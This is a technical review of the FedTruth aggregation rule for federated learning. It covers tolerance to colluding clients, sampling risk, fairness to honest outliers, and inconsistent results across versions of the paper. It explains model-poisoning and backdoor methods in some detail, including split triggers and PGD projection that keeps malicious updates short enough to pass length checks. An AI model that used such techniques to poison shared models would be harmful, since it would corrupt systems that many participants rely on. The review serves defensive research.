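A simple case shows that λ = 1 is too small in general, even though the geometric median might do better than the formula guarantees for its λ. Ten honest clients form two groups of five, with the groups one unit apart. Nine colluders send the same distant update, in a direction at right angles to the line between the groups. The honest average is halfway between the groups, and the estimate moves a distance y from there towards the colluders.

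Each client pulls with a force of 1, so the nine colluders pull with a force of 9, while the honest clients pull back with 10y/√(0.25 + y²). The two forces balance at y = 1.03. The honest diameter is 1, so the error is larger than the theorem allows, even though fewer than half of the 19 clients are malicious.

With four colluders and two honest groups of three, the estimate moves only 0.45 units, so this arrangement doesn't refute the theorem for ten clients. But the error reaches 3.5 diameters with 99 colluders and 100 honest clients, and it grows without limit as the share of colluders approaches half, so no fixed λ can cover every f below n/2.

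Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a stricter definition that compares the squared error with the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. They find that the geometric median is suboptimal under this definition too, because its guaranteed error doesn't approach zero as the share of attackers does, unlike that of the best possible rule.

Their remedy is nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. With ten clients and three attackers, each average covers seven updates, at least four of them honest. They prove that this step brings the geometric median's guarantee to within a constant factor of the best possible. Mixing could strengthen FedTruth in the same way, but the server would have to set a limit on the number of attackers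 and compare every pair of updates, neither of which FedTruth currently requires.

Even a corrected theorem would cover only one round at a time. To prove that training succeeds over many rounds, Farhadkhani and colleagues combine resilient averaging with momentum, where each client sends a running average of its current and past gradients. This reduces the random differences between honest clients, which can conceal malicious updates. In their experiments, either technique alone did poorly against some attacks. Their convergence proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. FedTruth doesn't use momentum and is meant to work with non-iid data.

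### What happens when the server samples at random

In the experiments by Ebron and colleagues, the server selects ten clients per round, and a fixed number of those ten then become malicious. In a real system, the server would draw clients from a population without knowing which are malicious, so the number of attackers would vary by chance from round to round.

If a share q of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients, the chance of exactly k malicious ones is

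C(10, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten. For q = 20%, the chance of exactly five is 252 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵ = 2.64%. Adding the chances of six to ten gives 3.28%. If rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.0328)¹⁰⁰, or 96%.

| Malicious share of the population | At least 5 of 10 in one round | At least once in 100 rounds | At least 6 of 10 in one round | At least once in 100 rounds |
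|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16% | 15% | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 96% | 0.64% | 47% |
| 30% | 15% | nearly 100% | 4.7% | 99% |

If 80% of the client population is honest, FedTruth's assumption will almost certainly be violated in at least one of 100 rounds. A test with exactly three attackers in every round is easier in this respect than one that draws clients from a population with 30% attackers, where about 15 of 100 rounds would have five or more attackers.

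The binomial formula slightly overestimates the risk for small populations, because each malicious client the server draws leaves fewer to draw. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the exact hypergeometric formula for sampling without replacement. With 20 malicious clients in a population of 100, the chance of drawing at least five is 2.5% rather than 3.3%. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is still 92%.

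Six colluders among ten clients can choose the estimate almost freely when the weighting function is 1/p, because the honest clients' weight shrinks towards zero. If the server's learning rate is 1, the colluders can all send the current model minus a model they have chosen, and the server will adopt their model. Later rounds without an attack may repair crude damage, but if the colluders plant a backdoor this way near the end of training, few rounds remain in which to remove it.

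*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) makes the same objection to combining robust rules with random sampling. When most of the sampled clients are malicious, no rule can reliably tell them from the honest ones if the server receives only the current round's updates.

### How many clients to sample

Sampling more clients in each round makes it less likely that at least half of them are malicious, because the malicious share of a large sample is usually close to that of the population. The table gives the chance of this happening in at least one of 100 rounds.

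| Clients per round | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.07% | 23% | 99% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 2.3% | 82% |
| 50 | below 0.001% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.2% |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a formula for a safe sample size. To keep attackers in the minority in all T rounds with probability c, it is enough to sample

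ln(4T/(1 − c)) / D + 2 clients, where D = −½ ln(4q(1 − q))

with the fraction rounded up. For 100 rounds and a probability of 99%, this gives 23 clients per round if 10% of the population is malicious, 50 at 20% and 124 at 30%. At 45%, it rises to 2,111, because even large samples then have a substantial chance of crossing one half. The formula is cautious. With 50 clients and 20% malicious, the actual risk is 0.02% instead of the permitted 1%.

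Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of sample size on a dataset of handwritten characters. The population had 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and training lasted 500 rounds. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, whereas the formula gives 57 for a 99% guarantee. Their theory also predicts diminishing returns from larger samples. With 1,000 clients and 20% malicious, sampling about 200 is enough to bring the lasting error to within a constant factor of the best possible.

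Other published calculations vary in caution and accuracy. *Holdout SGD* (2020) needs honest majorities among both its randomly chosen proposers and its voters, and its bound requires 35, 72 and 185 members for the same three shares of attackers. *FedVal* (2023) considers a defence that tolerates up to 40% malicious clients in rounds of 30, when 10% of the population is malicious. It adds up the chances of nine or more attackers, which gives a risk of 0.2% per round, but nine is only 30% of the round. Exceeding 40% takes at least 13 attackers, and the risk of that is about 0.0002%.

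Sampling ten times as many clients per round adds little work for FedTruth's server. The greater burden is communication, since all of those clients have to download the model, train it and return an update. If most clients in the population are malicious, a larger sample is also more likely to have a malicious majority.

### Attackers who choose when to take part

The calculations so far assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to participate. But honest clients' phones often drop out, while an attacker can keep its devices online all the time. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected malicious share among participants as

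q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·h)

where a and h are the chances that a malicious and an honest client take part. If 10% of the population is malicious and always available, and honest clients are available a fifth of the time, the malicious share of available clients is 36%. The chance of at least five attackers among ten then rises from 0.16% to 26%.

Rounds with few clients are a problem even if the attackers don't plan when they take part. Maric and Abbas simulate 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and give every client a 2% chance of taking part in each round. The average round has four clients, and in over 21% of rounds at least a third of them are malicious. In the same setting, malicious clients would reach FedTruth's threshold of one half in about 10% of rounds.

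They then test two remedies in a simulation that uses the coordinate-wise median against attackers who reverse the signs of their updates. Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients prevents the recurring errors but slows training. Holding updates over until at least eight have arrived keeps most of the speed. By the binomial formula, a round of exactly eight clients still has a 2.1% chance of being at least half malicious, so at least one such round remains likely over their 300 rounds. Updates held over from earlier rounds were also computed from older versions of the global model, which may add to the differences between honest clients.

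### Reputation, clustering and clean data

Excluding clients with a poor record, as Ebron and colleagues suggest, could help if most clients are honest and attackers gain a majority only in occasional rounds. Honest clients would build up good records in the other rounds, giving the server evidence that it lacks in a single round.

*Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which shares all three of FedTruth's authors, turns FedTruth's output into such a record. Its method, FRECA, scores clients in two ways, one of which is the client's final weight. In tests with eight clients and up to three attackers who amplified their models, the attackers' weights were close to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The difference between their weights and those of the other clients was less distinct on Fashion-MNIST.

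These tests used iid data, which makes honest clients easier to recognise. In another test without attackers, six clients each had images of one class and two had images of two classes. Those two received relatively low weights. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the weights can identify outliers and help detect attackers, but a server that expelled clients with low weights in this test would have removed two honest ones.

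FRECA's other score, the "net contribution", is the same for every client if the server follows the formulas exactly. It depends on g(pₖ)·dₖ, the client's unnormalised weight multiplied by its distance from the estimate. Zhang and colleagues use g(p) = 1/p, and pₖ is dₖ divided by the sum of all distances, so dₖ cancels out and the product equals that sum for every client. Some of the reported scores do differ, so the code may have combined distances from different passes or rescaled the results.

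A reputation system also depends on FedTruth having been right in earlier rounds. When attackers are the majority in a round, they get the higher weights, so a persistent majority would gain better reputations than the honest clients. Attackers who are a minority of the population can behave honestly until enough of them are selected in the same round, then attack. If 20% of clients are malicious and ten are selected at random each round, attackers would fill at least half of the places about once every 30 rounds. Ebron and colleagues see a similar weakness in RobustFed.

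The server may have no past updates by which to judge many of the clients. If it draws ten clients per round from a population of 10,000, at most 1,000 of them take part in 100 rounds. In their study of sampling, Allouah and colleagues make the related argument that methods relying on a client's earlier gradients are impractical if the server rarely selects the same client.

Ebron and colleagues also suggest clustering the updates before merging them, which they say could keep FedTruth effective against a malicious majority. This might work if the attackers don't coordinate. If four honest clients send similar updates and six attackers send random noise, the honest clients form the largest cluster. But if the six attackers collude and send similar updates, their cluster is larger. Clustering can separate the two groups, but the server still can't tell which one is honest, which is the same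 tie-breaking problem as before.

In FLTrust, a root dataset gives the server evidence that doesn't depend on the clients. Suppose the server's own update is 1, four honest clients send 1 and six attackers send −1. FLTrust gives the attackers no weight, despite their majority, and returns 1. With the same client updates, FedTruth's estimate would move towards −1 if it used Euclidean distance and 1/p.

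A clean root dataset helps less against backdoor updates that point in a similar direction to the server's. Suppose the server and four honest clients have the update (1, 0), while six attackers send (0.8, 0.6), where the second coordinate is the backdoor. The attackers' cosine similarity to the server's update is 0.8, so FLTrust gives each of them 80% of an honest client's weight. The merged update has a backdoor component of 0.33, compared with 0.15 if three of the ten clients were malicious. FedTruth with 1/p would converge on the attackers' 0.6. A root dataset therefore removes the strict need for an honest majority, but the number of attackers still affects the result.

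## What happens to honest clients with unusual data

Ebron and colleagues want FedTruth to keep the contributions of clients with under-represented data, but its weights depend only on distance. With 1/p and Euclidean distance, a client three times as far from the estimate as a typical client gets a third of the typical weight, whether it is honest or malicious.

### One unusual client among ten

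Suppose ten honest clients send updates with a common part of length 2. Nine deviate from it by 1, each in its own direction, and these deviations average to zero. The tenth client holds the only images of a rare class, so its update has an extra part of length 3, in a parameter that the other nine leave unchanged. The table shows how much of this rare part reaches the global update.

| Rule | Rare part in the global update |
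|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.30 |
| FedTruth, −log p and Euclidean distance | 0.18 |
| FedTruth, 1/p and Euclidean distance | 0.11 |
| FedTruth, 1/p and cosine distance | 0.08 |
| FLAME, if it keeps the client | 0.19 |
| FLAME, if it discards the client | 0 |
| Krum, coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | 0 |

Krum adopts the update of one of the nine typical clients. The median and the trimmed mean ignore the rare part because nine of the ten values for that parameter are zero. FLAME would probably discard the unusual client's update because it is at 60° to the others, which are only 39° apart. If FLAME kept the update, clipping it to the median length would remove more than a third of the rare part.

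FedTruth therefore preserves some of the rare-class update, which most of these rules lose, but an attacker who submitted a backdoor instead would also get 0.11 into the global update. The −log p function gives the honest client more weight for the same reason that it leaves distant colluders with 17%.

Unusual clients have more influence on the estimate when other clients share what makes them unusual. If three of the ten clients had the same rare part, 0.47 of it would remain in the estimate under 1/p and Euclidean distance, compared with 0.90 in a simple average. Three colluding attackers could move the estimate by the same amount.

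### Losses without any attacker

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that robust rules can fail on varied data even when every client is honest. In its simplest example, an odd number of clients each hold +1 or −1, in almost equal numbers. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1, whichever is slightly more common.

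Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a model on MNIST with 20 honest clients, making each successive digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy when the clients' data were non-iid, but the geometric median dropped from 98.62% with iid data to 82.60% with non-iid data. They explain that accuracies below 90% in this test mean the model learned only the two or three most common digits. FedTruth with 1/p and Euclidean distance should have the same weakness.

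### FedTruth's tests with skewed labels

Ebron and colleagues tested FedTruth on MNIST data with three of ten clients boosting their updates by a factor of 10. Each client's primary label made up 10%, 50%, 80% or 95% of its images, where 10% is close to an even mix of the ten digits.

The paper describes the same graph differently in two sections. In the section on non-iid data, it reports that FedTruth and FedTruth-layer lose some performance as the bias grows, but that after 100 rounds both "reach a top accuracy regardless of the non-iid bias degree". In an earlier section, it reports that accuracy drops and convergence slows at 95% bias. It attributes this to honest clients whose skewed data lead to a bad estimate, and adds that only FLTrust did better. The conference version contains both passages and lists a fifth setting, 30%, that is missing from its graph.

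Both accounts can be true if FedTruth learns slowly at 95% but catches up by round 100. "Top accuracy" could also mean the best result among methods without a root dataset. The text gives no final accuracies that would settle this.

Some of the slowdown would probably occur under any aggregation rule. If primary labels are random, the seven honest clients' primary labels cover only about five of the ten digits in a typical round.

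Boosting is also a fairly easy attack to defend against when clients' data varies. As described, the attackers multiply an ordinary update by 10, so the direction of their updates is harmless. Suppose that all ten original updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, an extreme case of varied data. In a simple average, each attacker's component is 1.0 and each honest client's is 0.10. With 1/p and Euclidean distance, these become 0.13 and 0.14, so the attackers contribute about as much as honest clients. FedTruth could therefore reach high accuracy at every level of bias even if it cannot tell an unusual honest client from an attacker whose update points in a harmful direction.

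### Why varied data lowers the tolerable share of attackers

An honest majority is necessary for any rule, but it may not be enough when honest clients disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement with two numbers, G and B. A client's gradient is the direction and rate at which its error rises as the parameters change. At every possible setting of the parameters, the honest clients' gradients must satisfy

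average of ‖client's gradient − mean gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖mean gradient‖²

G limits the disagreement that remains once the mean gradient is zero, when the model is at its best for the honest clients as a group. B limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the malicious share is below

1/(2 + B²)

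The limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B² is 1 and one quarter when B² is 2.

The proof uses clients that are nearly indifferent to a parameter's value. Suppose three of ten clients send updates that favor 0, three send updates that favor 100, and the other four are nearly indifferent. Either group of three could be the attackers. If the first group is malicious, the best value for the seven honest clients is close to 100, and if the second group is, it is close to 0. The four indifferent clients are honest in both cases but provide almost no evidence for either value, so the server faces a near tie even though 70% of the clients are honest. A larger B lowers the limit because it allows more indifference.

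Below the limit, some error remains no matter how long training lasts. For a standard class of well-behaved problems, this error is at least a constant times G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f of the n clients are malicious. The table gives the factor that multiplies G² for ten clients.

| Malicious clients among ten | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
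| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 2.00 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With three attackers, as in most of FedTruth's tests, raising B² from 0 to 1 quadruples the minimum error.

Allouah and colleagues also tested this limit on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed the signs of their updates. They trained a linear classifier with the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each preceded by nearest-neighbour mixing. Every combination failed once attackers exceeded about a quarter of the clients. FedTruth did better in its test at 95% bias, which had nearly as much label skew and 30% attackers. This is probably partly because the attack was milder, and the neural network may also have helped.

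The lasting error disappears if G is 0, meaning that one model can suit every honest client. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this to hold for networks with enough parameters to fit all the clients' data. They prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, as long as B² is small enough given the share of malicious clients.

### Bucketing, mixing and momentum

In bucketing, the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with +1 and −1, about half of random pairs contain one of each and average 0, so the median of the pair averages is usually 0, as it should be.

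Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on non-iid data. The table shows percent accuracy on the unbalanced digits without attackers and on balanced digits under a "mimic" attack. In this attack, five of 25 clients copy one honest client so that the aggregation rule gives that client too much weight.

| Rule | No attackers | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
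| Average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing recovered most of the geometric median's losses in both tests, so it would probably help FedTruth too. In the earlier rare-class example, pairing clients at random raises the rare part of the estimate from 0.11 to about 0.15.

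With bucketing, however, one attacker contaminates the average of a whole bucket. If ten clients, three of them attackers, are randomly split into five buckets of two, the attackers land in three different buckets two thirds of the time. Most of the averages are then contaminated, and FedTruth loses the majority it needs. Bucketing is safer with one or two attackers among ten, or with more clients per round. In their paper on nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues make the related argument that random grouping weakens the worst-case guarantee.

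Their own method avoids the random grouping but barely helps a lone outlier. If the server allows for three attackers, each mixed update is an average of seven neighbouring updates. The unusual client is not among the nearest neighbours of any of the nine typical clients, so the rare part of its update remains only in its own average, at 3/7 = 0.43. Even a simple average of the ten mixed updates would reduce that to 0.04. Mixing improves the accuracy guarantee for the group but removes nearly all of this client's unusual contribution.

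Centred clipping did well in the table without bucketing. It scales back any update beyond a maximum distance from a reference point, then averages the results. An unusual client within that distance therefore keeps its full influence, whereas FedTruth reduces a client's weight at every distance. But centred clipping requires the server to choose the maximum distance, and a large one also helps attackers.

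Momentum only smooths out the chance differences between batches of a client's own data. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the running average covers roughly ten gradients. This makes an honest outlier more consistent from round to round, but it doesn't make a client with only sevens resemble one with only threes. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against the strongest attacks on non-iid data.

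### Which hospitals lose influence

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested robust rules on medical data divided between real institutions. The datasets cover heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). The table gives the global model's average score, in percent, when the server defends against one attacker but nobody attacks. All rules treat the institutions equally, whatever their size.

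| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | not applicable | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The median rules, the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave the least influence to institutions with the most distant updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, and the geometric median gave it 66% of an equal share. In the skin data, it was the largest centre, which holds 53% of the images but got 43% of an equal share. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%. These rules therefore do not always disadvantage small clients, but they may harm the global model more when the outlier holds most of the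 data.

Weighting by the amount of data also let the largest skin centre, which had more than half of the weight, determine the geometric median almost alone. FedTruth avoids this because it ignores dataset size. Bucketing helps little in such small groups, since four hospitals would form only two buckets.

Malkani also trained again without the attacking institution, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that institution's honest data. When the largest skin centre turned malicious, the geometric median lost 7.7 points from the missing data and 3.3 from the attack. FedTruth's non-iid tests have no such control, so it is unclear how much of the drop at 95% bias the attackers caused. The hospital models were all linear, so their results may not carry over to deeper networks.

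*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Touat and colleagues found classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups.

Some systems try to help clients for whom the model performs badly. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its own loss raised to the power q, so clients with larger losses have more influence. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the length of an update then no longer distinguishes an honest client with a high loss from an attacker who scales up a malicious update. FedTruth with 1/p would largely cancel this extra influence, because it gives longer updates lower weights. *FUSE* uses a small trusted dataset to tell honest clients from attackers, whereas FedTruth is meant to work without one.

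### Paying clients by their weight

FRECA, the scoring method that Zhang and colleagues built on FedTruth, is meant to help select clients and share profits. Honest clients with unusual data could therefore lose money as well as influence if their weights are unfair.

The usual standard for such scores is the Shapley value, which averages how much a client improves the model over every possible group of other clients. A faster alternative, leave-one-out, measures how much accuracy falls without the client. Both require test data. FRECA uses only the updates and took 1.5 seconds per round with eight clients, compared with 18 for leave-one-out and 292 for the Shapley value.

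Clients with unusual data don't always get a low weight. One test of the score based on FedTruth's weights used eight clients with equal amounts of data but between one and ten labels each. The weights mostly agreed with the other measures, with some exceptions. On MNIST, for example, a client with a single label got a relatively high weight. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the client held about 70% of the images with that label.

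FedTruth's low weights for the two honest clients with two labels each are more troubling. The other six had one label each. No two clients shared a label and each label had the same number of images, so these two held twice as much data as each of the others and were the only source for four of the ten labels. Their Shapley and leave-one-out scores were roughly similar to everyone else's. With twice the data, they trained for twice as many steps, so their updates were probably longer and farther from the estimate.

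If the server paid clients according to their weights, these two would earn less than clients who supplied half as much data. Paying by FRECA's other score would avoid this, but only because its formula treats every client alike, including any attackers.

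## What the tests against Byzantine and backdoor attacks found

In tests by Ebron and colleagues, FedTruth usually kept boosted and noisy updates from ruining the model. The backdoor results differ between versions of the paper. Under the basic distributed attack, the backdoor worked on fewer than 10% of the attacker's images in the conference version but on more than 60% in the March 2025 preprint.

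### The experimental design

The tests use three image datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For digits and clothing, the clients train a small convolutional network for 100 rounds. It has about 420,000 parameters, judging by its description. For photographs, they train ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, for 1,000 rounds. Each round has ten clients, usually three of them malicious, and 80% of each client's images have that client's primary label.

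The tests compare FedTruth with FedAvg, Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME. FedAvg has no defence, so it serves as the baseline. The tests omit RFA, RobustFed and TDFL, the methods most similar to FedTruth, so they can't establish whether FedTruth improves on the geometric median or on earlier uses of truth discovery.

Ebron and colleagues mention no repeated runs and give no error ranges, so each result may come from a single run. Chance could affect these results a lot. If primary labels are random, none of the seven honest clients has a given digit as its primary label in 48% of rounds (0.9⁷). Accuracy may then dip and recover from one round to the next, and a figure from round 100 depends partly on which clients took part in the last few rounds. Most of the backdoor figures are bounds, such as "below 10%", rather than exact values.

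The conference version and the March preprint leave out several settings needed to replicate the tests, including the size of the random noise, the number of values the trimmed mean drops and the total number of clients.

### Boosted updates on handwritten digits

In the boosting test, malicious clients multiply an ordinary update by 10. If all the updates had the same length and direction before boosting, one attacker among ten clients would make a simple average 1.9 times as long as it should be (0.9 from the honest clients plus 1.0 from the attacker), and four attackers would make it 4.6 times as long. Even a single attacker would contribute more than half of the average, so its data, mostly images of one digit, would outweigh the data of the nine honest clients combined.

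On MNIST, only FedAvg did badly with one attacker, but the trimmed mean also failed with two or more. Three attackers had no visible effect on FedTruth. With four, the highest share tested, FedTruth, FedTruth-layer and the median learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy after 100 rounds, while Krum, FLAME and FLTrust were unaffected. Of those last three, only FLTrust has the advantage of clean data on the server.

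The slowdown at four attackers is expected of a method close to the geometric median. In the earlier calculation, with colluders at a single distant point, three attackers among ten shifted the geometric median by 0.47 times the honest spread. The same calculation gives 0.89 for four attackers, almost twice as much. The comparison is rough because the boosted updates in this test don't coincide, but it is consistent with the median's similar slowdown.

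The trimmed mean may have failed because it was set to drop too few values. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for some parameter, and three attackers send 10. If the server drops one value from each end, two of the tens remain and the average is 3.3. If it drops three from each end, the average is 1.15. When the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, the result always falls within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean in these tests coped with one attacker and failed with two, so it probably dropped only one value from each end. With a better setting, it might have compared much better with FedTruth.

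### Boosted updates on clothing and photographs

FedTruth did better relative to the other rules on the other two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, according to the March preprint, both of its variants finished ahead of every other rule with two, three or four attackers. Plain FedTruth's final accuracy was higher than FedTruth-layer's with three or four attackers and lower with one or two. Ebron and colleagues think this is because FedTruth-layer is more sensitive to small changes. But each attacker's update is ten times its normal length, which is a large change regardless of the number of attackers.

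The account of the test with one attacker contradicts itself by listing FLTrust and Krum both among the rules whose accuracy ended below 50% and among those that converged. With four attackers, Krum beat FLTrust, and Ebron and colleagues suspect that FLTrust's root dataset was unrepresentative in that experiment. Repeating the test with new root datasets would have shown whether the result came from that dataset or from a general weakness in FLTrust.

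With three attackers, FedTruth and FedTruth-layer had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their lead over FLTrust, the median and Krum was slight until about round 225. The lead appeared after about 250 rounds with two attackers and 200 with four, so a 100-round test would not have shown it. In the June 2025 preprint, Ebron and colleagues report that both variants end above 60% accuracy in every setting, while FLTrust and Krum end slightly below 40% in one of them.

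Some CIFAR-10 figures can't be right as written. The March preprint reports accuracy between 0% and 1% for FedAvg and the trimmed mean throughout training, and the June preprint reports that the median's accuracy settled at 1% in one setting. The test set has ten equally common classes, so a model that always predicts the same class still scores 10%, as RobustFed did when it collapsed on the same dataset. These figures probably come from a mistake in the measurement or its description. The three rules may still have failed, but the error is a reason for caution about the other numbers from these graphs.

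### Random noise

In the second Byzantine test, three attackers add Gaussian noise to their models. On MNIST, FedTruth matched FLTrust's accuracy and did not learn much more slowly than usual. FLAME and Krum were slower and less accurate, and FedAvg did not converge within 100 rounds. Boosting the noisy updates did not affect FedTruth.

Because FedTruth matched FLTrust's accuracy, Ebron and colleagues conclude that FedTruth "can actually find the ground truth of the model updates". Equal accuracy is weak evidence for this, because many sequences of updates lead to equally accurate models. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which clients are honest, and could test the claim directly by measuring the distance between FedTruth's estimate and the average of the honest clients' updates in every round.

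On Fashion-MNIST, the two variants of FedTruth and FLTrust again did best, although FLTrust's accuracy dipped around rounds 30, 50 and 90. The median reached 70% accuracy when the attackers boosted their noisy updates, higher than without boosting. Ebron and colleagues suggest that boosting made the malicious models easier to recognise. But the median depends on whether a value lies above or below the middle, and hardly at all on how far away it is, so boosting shouldn't help it much. The improvement may just be variation between runs.

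On CIFAR-10, FedTruth-layer was one of the few methods that converged, and both FedTruth variants stayed among the best. Adding boosting slightly reduced the accuracy of all the other rules after 1,000 rounds.

FedTruth performed well against Byzantine attacks fairly consistently across datasets. However, boosting and large random noise both produce unusually long updates, which are easy to detect by Euclidean distance. Ebron and colleagues report no test with reversed updates, which can move the model in the wrong direction without being long. The introduction to the conference version also lists an amplification attack, but the results cover only boosting and noise.

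### The three backdoor attacks

In a distributed backdoor attack, which Xie, Huang, Chen and Li introduced in 2019, the attackers divide the trigger among themselves. Suppose the trigger is a row of six white pixels. The first attacker adds the first two to its training images, the second adds the next two and the third adds the last two, and all three use the same wrong label. Each update contains only part of the backdoor, so it may look less unusual. The server combines the parts when it averages the updates, and the attackers activate the backdoor with all six pixels.

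In the conference version, Ebron and colleagues write that the attackers' images in all three attacks have a trigger at the last pixel in the bottom right corner. One pixel can't be divided among three attackers. If the distributed attackers share this pixel and also add their own pieces to the background, their updates are probably more alike than in the original attack.

An edge-case attack uses unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have, so few honest updates counteract the backdoor. In these tests, the inputs are digits from Swedish church records. Each attacker adds 20% as many Swedish digits as it has images with the targeted label, so the attack's strength varies greatly when the data is skewed. An attacker with 100 images has about 80 matching images if the targeted digit is its primary label, and adds 16 Swedish ones. Otherwise it has only about two matching images, and 20% of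 two is less than one. If primary labels are random, none of the three attackers has the targeted digit as its primary label in 0.9³ = 73% of rounds. With larger datasets, attackers could add a few Swedish digits in those rounds too, but the attack would still be much weaker than in the remaining 27%.

The third attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps the malicious model close to the global model. In the attack that Ebron and colleagues cite, by Wang, Sreenivasan and others in 2020, the attacker trains on poisoned data and regularly checks how far its model wₖ has moved from the global model w. If the distance exceeds a radius r, the attacker replaces wₖ with

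w + r · (wₖ − w)/‖wₖ − w‖

This keeps the direction of the change but shortens it to length r. For example, if w is (1, 1) and training moves the attacker's model to (4, 5), the change is (3, 4), which has length 5. If r is 1, the attacker shortens the change to (0.6, 0.8), and the model ends at (1.6, 1.8). The update's length is then at most r, so a server that checks for long updates won't detect it.

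Ebron and colleagues describe this attack correctly in an appendix but test a different one from Torchattacks, a software library for making adversarial examples. These are images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. The library's method is also called projected gradient descent, but it projects the image instead of the model. At each step, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, then cuts back any change that exceeds a limit. That limit is about ten times larger in the conference version than in the March preprint.

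This procedure does not limit the length of the attacker's update, so the test measures how FedTruth handles clients that train on perturbed images. It provides little evidence about an attacker who deliberately stays close to the global model. Huang and colleagues' tests of RFA are more relevant to that attack. In those tests, the geometric median left a stronger backdoor on CIFAR-10 than plain averaging did.

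### Conflicting results between versions

The conference version tests only the basic form of each attack. The preprints add constrain-and-scale and boosting by 10/3. The table gives backdoor accuracy for plain FedTruth on MNIST with three attackers. The March preprint has two columns, one for its comparison with the rival rules and one for its comparison of distance measures.

| Attack | Conference version | March 2025, against rivals | March 2025, cosine distance | June 2025, cosine distance |
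|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, basic | below 10% | above 60% | backdoor removed | below 5% |
| Edge-case, basic | below 10% | below 15% and also 60% | below 15% | below 15% |
| Edge-case, boosted | not tested | below 5% | below 5% | 60% |
| Edge-case, constrain-and-scale | not tested | below 5% | below 20% | 30% |
| PGD, basic | below 20% | above 40% | below 5% | below 5% |
| PGD, boosted | not tested | above 40% | below 5% | below 5% |
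| PGD, constrain-and-scale | not tested | no figure | below 5% | below 5% |

The edge-case entry has two values because successive paragraphs of the March appendix describe the same graph differently. In the first, Ebron and colleagues place FedTruth among the most robust methods, with a final backdoor accuracy below 15%. In the second, they write that FedTruth had difficulty removing the backdoor and reached 60% by round 100. They also write that FedAvg "mostly removed" the backdoor in the first paragraph and that it struggled to do so in the second. FLTrust's result under constrain-and-scale is also inconsistent. They list it both with the methods that finished below 5% and with a weaker group that finished below 40%.

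These results don't clearly show whether FedTruth is better than no defence. The next table compares it with FedAvg under the basic attacks.

| Basic attack | FedTruth, conference | FedAvg, conference | FedTruth, March 2025 | FedAvg, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | below 10% | no final figure | above 60% | at most 60% |
| Edge-case | below 10% | about 20% | below 15% and also 60% | below 40%, but also a failure |
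| PGD | below 20% | 80% | above 40% | at most 40% |

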